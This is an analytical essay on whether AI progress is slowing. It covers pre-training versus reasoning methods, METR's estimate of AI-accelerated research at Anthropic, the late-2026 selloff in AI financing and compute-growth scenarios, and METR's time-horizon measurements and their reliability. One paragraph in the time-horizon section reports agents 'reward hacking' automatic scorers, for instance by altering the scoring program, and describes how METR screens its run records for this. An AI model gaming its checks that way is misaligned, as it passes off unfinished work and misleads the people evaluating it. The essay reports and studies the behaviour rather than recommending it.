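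Pre-training alone yielded less than companies had hoped. OpenAI spent heavily on scale for GPT-4.5, which set the last record in Epoch AI's series for models without reasoning, at 137.6. But it scored 5 points lower than o1, which OpenAI had trained with a new method and released ten weeks earlier.

The warnings about pre-training were still too sweeping. GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning, so on this index pre-training had not slowed down, although it had become poor value compared with reasoning. Companies also kept investing in it. Google credited improvements in pre-training for part of Gemini 3's success, and OpenAI lists pre-training among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Although companies have an interest in saying that their expensive methods work, they also have good reason to drop any that don't.

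Ord's warning about cost has held up in part. The best available result keeps getting more expensive, but the price of a given result can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found on its own index that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's previous model but cost about 60% more per task. It also matched Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for the Claude model.

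Those who warned of a slowdown had good evidence that pre-training was getting too expensive, but they were wrong about the field as a whole. Marcus and some of the press treated this evidence as if it applied to language models in general, even though companies were already selling models that had improved through a second input.

### Whether another replacement is in sight

The warnings continued in November 2026, when Stanford's AI100 project, a long-running study of the field, concluded that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive, as Ord expects, progress will depend on finding another input.

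AI that does AI research is the leading candidate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns so far.

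Outsiders can't check much of this. The estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released, while Epoch AI's figures for public models show a steady trend. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Globaia reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that AI improving AI will become a self-reinforcing process. He later summarized his reason as diminishing returns at every step. In his view, each discovery would still be harder than the last even if AI replaced human researchers entirely.

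A second candidate is running many copies of a model at once. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that this helps agents get through many problems quickly, but that the gains on harder problems shrink fast and may stop altogether. He admits that the evidence comes from few experiments.

A third possibility is a model that keeps learning from its own experience after training. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. The first results suggest that they struggle to do so. A model that could learn this way would address part of Marcus's objection, because it could learn from its first failures on an unfamiliar problem instead of waiting for the next round of training.

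Automated research is the only one of the three with evidence of a large effect on overall progress, and that evidence comes mainly from one company. In November 2024, by contrast, anyone could already use o1-preview and see what the new method did.

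## The fall in AI financing since October 2026, and what less money would do to progress

The methods that have kept language models improving need ever more computing power, and companies increasingly borrow to buy it. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest data centers. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other lasting equipment, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Reuters reported on December 2, in an article on CNA, that AI borrowers of all kinds have issued more than $500 billion of debt this year.

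Investors began to turn against this spending in October 2026. So far they have pushed down the prices of AI shares and bonds, but the spending was still growing in the latest figures.

### How the selloff unfolded

Lenders were already nervous in mid-October. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) saw signs of this in the high interest rates and credit-rating provision of a debt deal for a Norwegian project that Anthropic backs.

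Two weeks later the hyperscalers published their results. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (the cash left after running costs and investments) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, and the three companies and Microsoft together lost almost $900 billion in market value.

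The older businesses that pay for the data centers were also slowing. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11%, the slowest rate since it began publishing the figure in 2022, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

In November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors began to weigh tougher AI regulation and more obstacles to building data centers. On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over personal behavior that conflicted with the company's code of conduct. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the board ruled out his return. Nvidia had rehired him by November 25, and the resulting rally had already faded, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

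In a Bank of America survey of 169 fund managers between November 6 and 12, just over half (52%) expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, Mint reports. The managers had also made their largest monthly cut to technology holdings since June 2006. Only 3% expected a recession, CNA notes, so they were worried about AI rather than the economy. The survey shows only what investors expect, and companies such as Amazon make their own decisions about what to build.

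### What happened to the bonds

A bond's *spread* is the extra yield investors demand for holding it instead of a safe government bond. They measure it in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a government bond yields 4% and a data-center bond yields 7%, the spread is 300 basis points.

Reuters compared the spreads of 110 AI-related bonds over three months. The table shows how much they widened, using the figures published by CNA.

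| Borrower | Increase in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, with CoreWeave as tenant | 290 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Data-center projects (median) | 118 |
| Black Pearl Compute, with Amazon as tenant | 61 |
| Chipmakers (median) | 30 |
| Major cloud companies (median) | 18 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 15 |

An increase of 118 basis points adds $11.8 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion. Most bonds pay a fixed rate, so the increase mainly affects companies that still need to borrow, such as those with half-built data centers.

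Data-center projects are risky because the owner pays for land and equipment long before the rent starts. Investors also care a great deal about the tenant. Galaxy's spread widened almost five times as much as Black Pearl's, although the two are in the same business.

CoreWeave, a *neocloud* (a company that specializes in renting out AI chips), owed about $47 billion at the end of September. Its unsecured bonds now yield around 17.5%. Funding further growth at that rate would be very expensive, but CoreWeave says it plans to avoid unsecured borrowing through 2027. It expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which covers more than 90% of the related spending and gives the lender a claim on its Nvidia chips if it defaults. The 17.5% yield therefore reflects investors' fear more than CoreWeave's actual borrowing costs.

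### Circular financing

In *circular financing*, a supplier gives its customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $2 billion in sales. At a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, it has exchanged chips that cost $500 million to make for a $2 billion stake, and no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

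The British neocloud Nscale shows how long such a chain can get. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Nvidia supplies its chips, owns shares in it and committed $2 billion to its latest financing. Anthropic is Nscale's biggest customer, with a contract worth up to $44.6 billion, but the campus for that contract needs at least another $30 billion.

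Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Nvidia therefore has a stake in both the company that rents the chips and the one that buys them.

On November 26 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and was tying more of the financial system together. It also said that trouble at one company can make lenders warier of similar projects, Business Standard reports. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if this money runs out, they may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all.

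The danger of this circular financing depends on how much money comes from outside it. Anthropic's financing is far from a closed loop. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, and companies in its supply chain provided 22% of what it raised that month. It also took in almost $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Nscale is much more exposed, with $105.8 billion in signed contracts and only $307.5 million in revenue for the first nine months of the year.

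### The case for a bubble and the case against

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says he had expected something like this since 2023. He argued then that AI companies were all training similar models on similar data, so none could keep a lead, and price wars would eat up the profits. By November 13, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. Marcus thought this looked like "a bubble popping", but he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. According to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, he considers the neoclouds the most vulnerable because they need financing, which is getting more expensive.

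Strategists at two big banks were more optimistic. Morgan Stanley's team said the spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and Goldman Sachs expected American shares to rise 17% over the next 12 months. Both banks had a financial incentive to be optimistic, since they were the lead managers of Anthropic's share sale.

Both sides could cite Anthropic's share sale as evidence. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range. At that price, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) called the sale the biggest share offering in history. Less than a week after trading began, the price was well below $83.

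Revenue is better evidence than share prices, but some revenue figures are more reliable than others. American rules require an audit of a company's annual accounts before it goes public. Quarterly results and *run rates* (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) don't need an audit.

| Company | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion, quarter to October 25 | Published quarterly result, unaudited |
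| Anthropic | $4.58 billion, 2025 | Annual result from the prospectus |
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly result, unaudited |
| Anthropic | $81 billion a year, October 31 | Run rate, unaudited |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year, late November | Press report of a run rate, unaudited |
| Nscale | $307.5 million, first nine months of 2026 | Preliminary, unaudited |

Nvidia reported that its revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier. The company expects about $130 billion in the current quarter. It also raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure*. Customers are therefore still buying chips, but these figures don't measure whether they can make a profit from them.

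Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* is wrong to attribute most of the company's $80 billion net loss in the first half of the year to computing costs, which were only about $9 billion in those six months. Reuters points to items connected with bonds that holders can convert into shares. When a company's value rises sharply, so does the value of what it owes those holders, and the increase can count as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

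OpenAI is the more worrying case. Its revenue run rate in late November was almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German article based on a Wall Street Journal report. In September, Axios had cited unnamed sources for a run rate near $70 billion, about $20 billion higher. Revenue probably didn't fall that much in two months, so the two reports may measure different things, or one of them is wrong. OpenAI has reportedly reserved about $750 billion of computing capacity, equal to 15 years of revenue at the lower rate.

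Anthropic's commitments are even larger, at $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). But they run until 2045, and a little over $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months. Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate would just about cover that if it had no other expenses, so it needs either more growth or more outside funding.

Marcus is right that several of these companies depend on investors' patience, but he is less convincing about demand. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48% and Amazon's by 39%, although some of that came from AI companies spending investors' money. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that none of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. They answered between May and July, before the selloff, so their plans may have changed.

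### Whether anyone has cut spending

In October, Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, the only cut among the four largest hyperscalers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans.

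Plans and forecasts for 2027 point steeply upward:

- Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion, up from about $200 billion in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. It will give further details with its fourth-quarter results.
- SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers, plans $278 billion, up from $88.1 billion in 2026.
- Bank of America estimated that hyperscalers would spend $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.
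- The research firm TrendForce forecast more than $1.5 trillion for nine American and Chinese companies, 60% more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Analysts have since begun to trim such forecasts. Yet *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) notes that companies that rent out chips say they have customers lined up for years. Oracle expects its spending to fall, but not until its 2029 fiscal year, after two record years. It says it will then pay for its growth without outside money (聯合新聞網, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, 2026).

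### From money to computing power

A complete refusal to lend would hurt the hyperscalers less than one might expect from the debt figures. In their latest quarter, Oracle and the four largest hyperscalers spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Without borrowing, they could together have spent about $199 billion, which is 86% of the actual amount and nearly twice the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier.

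This is a rough upper limit. It leaves nothing for dividends or repaying old debt, and only Microsoft covered its spending from its own operations. Some of the cash came from customers such as OpenAI, which might pay less if their own investors withdrew. The neoclouds have no comparable income. Still, a financing squeeze alone looks more likely to hold total spending roughly flat than to make it collapse.

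Even then, the supply of computing power would keep growing for several years. Suppose a company buys 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of chips in five successive years, and each chip lasts five years. It then owns 31 units. If it keeps buying 16 a year, it will own 46 the next year, then 60, 72 and 80, where the total stops growing. Its supply grows for four years after its purchases level off, even if chips never improve.

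Shorter-lived equipment would make the effects of less money appear sooner. About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending last quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Companies have to keep replacing these assets to maintain their existing capacity.

### From computing power to capability

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown up to fivefold a year, and that computing power per dollar on AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 1.4-fold a year. At the fivefold rate, spending on the largest training runs must have grown about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

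Capital spending at the four largest hyperscalers grew only 1.84-fold over the past year. Training compute grew faster, probably mostly because developers devoted a larger share of their chips to the biggest runs and trained for longer. They can't raise that share forever, so growth in training compute could slow even if investors keep providing plenty of money.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that this requirement halves about every eight months, so a fixed amount of compute achieves nearly three times as much each year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in *effective compute*, or what the hardware can do with the latest methods. That is now 5 × 3, or 15-fold a year.

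The scaling laws suggest that equal multiplications of compute bring roughly comparable steps in ability. If that also holds for the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose best score has been rising by 14 points a year, then:

points per year = 14 × ln(growth in effective compute) / ln(15)

| Scenario | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 5× | 3× | 15× | 14 |
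| Spending flat, methods improve as before | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 7.4 |
| Spending flat, methods slow down in proportion | 1.4× | 1.26× | 1.76× | 2.9 |
| Spending flat, methods stop improving | 1.4× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.7 |

With flat spending, progress slows by half if researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate, and by nearly 90% if they find none. A one-time cut matters less than a long freeze, because if budgets halved and then stayed at that level, cheaper hardware would make up the loss in about two years.

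The result depends heavily on how much of recent progress came from better methods. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, progress would still be about 9 points a year with flat spending. The threefold estimate was based on models that came before the reasoning models of 2024, which were an improvement in methods.

The third scenario is the most important to get right because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. They have to train models to find out which ideas work, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker based a forecast on this link between computing power and better methods in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

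They assumed that time horizons depend on training compute and on methods, and that methods improve with the compute companies invest. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would take about 19 months to double.

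The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years. Under those projections, AI models would reach a one-month time horizon, at an 80% success rate, seven years later than if the past trend continued.

This is a useful correction to forecasts that extend the trend as though computing power were free. But compute grew as methods improved over the period, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if only one of them slowed. The model also assumes that AI can't improve its own methods fast enough to make up for a shortage of chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, which would put the company between the second and third rows of the table if its budget stopped growing.

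Chinese companies now offer a real-world test of the calculation. In November the United States tightened its limits on their access to advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing this access could stretch its major release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Moonshot has an interest in making the restrictions look harmful, and a late release may still be a large improvement. Still, its estimate is consistent with the calculation, which suggests an effect between a slight delay and a complete stop.

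### The limits set by power and memory chips

Electricity is in short supply as well as money. In November, S&P downgraded the bonds of the data-center company Edged Compute because delays in power transmission had pushed the opening of its Chicago facility into 2028, even though investors had already lent the money.

Announced projects go far beyond what companies are paying for. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) cites a count of 190 gigawatts of planned data centers and Huang's estimate that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5–15 trillion, but those figures multiply to $15.2–19 trillion. The four largest hyperscalers would need 21 to 26 years to spend that much at their current rate. Most of these plans would therefore have to wait even if lenders were enthusiastic, and canceling some of them wouldn't reduce the computing power available next year.

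The price of memory chips affects how much computing each dollar buys. Zitron links to a Tom's Hardware report that one of Nvidia's latest systems costs $7.8 million to build, with memory making up about a quarter of that. If memory prices doubled, the system would cost about 25% more, and computing per dollar would improve about 1.12-fold in a year instead of 1.4-fold. Hood expects higher memory costs to account for some of the growth in Microsoft's spending in the first half of 2027, so part of that increase would buy no extra computing power.

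The effects of these shortages and the financing squeeze partly overlap. While power is a tighter limit than money, a company that loses a loan may lose only a project it couldn't have switched on anyway. A squeeze that lasted for years would do more harm, because power plants, transmission lines and memory factories also take years to build, and their owners need to believe there will still be buyers when construction ends.

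## Would language models stall on tasks longer than a few minutes?

A shortage of money or electricity could hold AI back, but progress could also plateau without one. In one version of this scenario, large language models stay good at small jobs, such as answering a question or fixing a line of code, but improve little at tasks that take a skilled person longer than a few minutes.

Some published forecasts consider a broader stall, in AI progress generally. Progress stalls in one of the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, along with steady progress and a sharp acceleration. The prediction that language models would stall on tasks longer than a few minutes is easier to test because it includes a specific task length. But the answer depends on how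 often the model has to succeed and who decides whether it has.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
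2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

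S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Several short tasks don't add up to a long one. For example, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

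### The literal scenario is out of date

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% horizons for several well-known models. The last row adds METR's figure from May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
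| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |

A limit of a few minutes would have fairly described GPT-4. Models have since exceeded that limit by a factor of more than 200, measured by the length of tasks they complete 50% of the time. They have also exceeded it at an 80% success rate. METR put the length of tasks that Claude Mythos Preview completes 80% of the time at 3 hours 6 minutes.

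Progress was always unlikely to stop at tasks of a few minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of METR's chart overstates progress, but models have now covered the harder range too.

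Language models have passed the limit of a few minutes even when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. This *no-CoT* (no chain of thought) setting shows how much a model can work out before it starts to answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a loose estimate because Astra solved nearly all of the paper's tasks. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

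METR has the same problem with long tasks, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When an agent solves nearly all the hard tasks, METR has little evidence of where its abilities end.

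Measurements are also weakest for the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of these and had estimated the times for the other 26.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such weaknesses matter. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's people were all faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The exact figure of 16 hours therefore deserves little trust, but such weaknesses can't easily account for the growth. METR may also have given its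 harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR's newest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

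### What a constant failure rate predicts

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. In May, Marcus called 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and argued that a chart drawn at that level does not address reliability. He pointed out that models have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks when the bar is 80% success, and more when it is 95%.

Toby Ord, who made the case in 2025 that reinforcement learning was getting too expensive, also proposed a simple rule for working out horizons at higher success rates. He supposed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The 50% horizon then acts as a half-life:

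S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 16 hours, an agent finishes 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon at a success rate *s* is t = h × log₂(1/s), where *h* is the half-life. The table compares Ord's rule with METR's curve, drawn through the two published values for Claude Mythos Preview, at 50% and 80% success. Only those two values are measurements.

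| Success rate | Horizon under Ord's rule | Horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon is about 40% shorter than Ord's rule predicts. The true gap may be larger, since 16 hours is a minimum. But Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for the same model, which would make the gap smaller.

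Earlier models' 80% time horizons were also shorter than Ord's rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The rule predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For o3, it predicts 30 minutes, and METR measured 20.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest. Much of the failure comes from tasks the model can't do, whereas Ord's rule assumes that failure happens by chance and can affect any task.

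A mixture like this shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half its tasks and five hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 16 hours and its 80% horizon is about 3 hours 25 minutes, close to the measured value. Nearly all the early failures occur on the harder tasks. The agent's 99% horizon is about 8 minutes, which lies between the two values in the table.

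At 99% success, current models may be limited to tasks of a few minutes, but that limit seems to have risen quickly. METR's curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, and the horizon grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview, in well under a year. Both numbers are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have.

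IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* cites OpenAI's claim that, on a newer benchmark of questions about spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91% (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). If it always got the same questions right and always failed the others, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5%. The difference matters to users because asking again or taking a majority vote corrects random mistakes but doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

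### Why small gains per step can matter so much

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper, Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues used almost the same mathematics to make a hopeful argument. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is:

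n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same gain is less than one percentage point and would look as if progress had ended. This is one way that time horizons can keep doubling even when a scaling law has diminishing returns.

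The researchers wanted to test execution alone, so they removed the need for planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

Many of the models made no mistakes on the first turn, so a short test would have shown no difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate much longer than the smaller ones. Even so, Qwen3-32B, one of the best models tested without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

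Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. A model trained to predict text tends to continue the patterns in a transcript, including its mistakes. Larger models had this weakness too.

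Reasoning models largely avoided it and could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

These results help explain why reasoning lengthened time horizons so quickly. In real work, an agent can often recover from a mistake by noticing and correcting it. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step and catches nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9%, so it can complete about ten times as many steps before a mistake goes uncorrected. An agent that becomes more error-prone after a mistake loses this advantage, because it is less reliable when it has to make the correction.

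The argument is better at showing that long tasks are possible than at predicting when models will master them. Adding up numbers is also an odd stand-in for a long task. Ten people could split the list and combine their totals, so METR would class the work as many short tasks. In debugging a complicated program, by contrast, each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. The hard part is deciding what to do next, and the formula takes the steps as given.

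In one of METR's experiments, agents ran into something like this. The experiment uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six AI models continue from there, with up to $10,000 for each run. Most of the effort in this work goes into ideas that fail. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, for each further 1% of speed.

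GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calls the budget up to which an agent gives better value than a person its *expenditure horizon*, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, so the best agents' horizon was well beyond a few minutes. The agents started fast but fell behind people as the budget grew, a pattern METR has also noticed in other tests.

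### Tests with automatic scores and work without them

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and clear criteria that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with or competing against others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace many workers.

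METR's other findings support some of this criticism. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program does the scoring. A program might check only that code runs, for example, while a colleague would also want it to be readable and fit the rest of the project.

An agent may also cheat automatic scoring by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, perhaps by changing the program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for these "reward hacks" in the records of its runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. Any cheating they miss would lengthen the horizon, especially for the strongest models, whose results depend on a few dozen long tasks.

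Models do worse on tests of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI employees had needed done. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. In an exercise included in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

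Each of these tests gives a single reading, though, and a stall would show up only in repeated measurements.

In one METR comparison, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is evidence against a stall on longer work, at least when a person stays involved. But the task still had a number to improve, and reinforcement learning helps most on tasks like that.

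### What OpenAI's own research tasks show

OpenAI has published the most useful series of estimates so far. It covers how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without human help, with the tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

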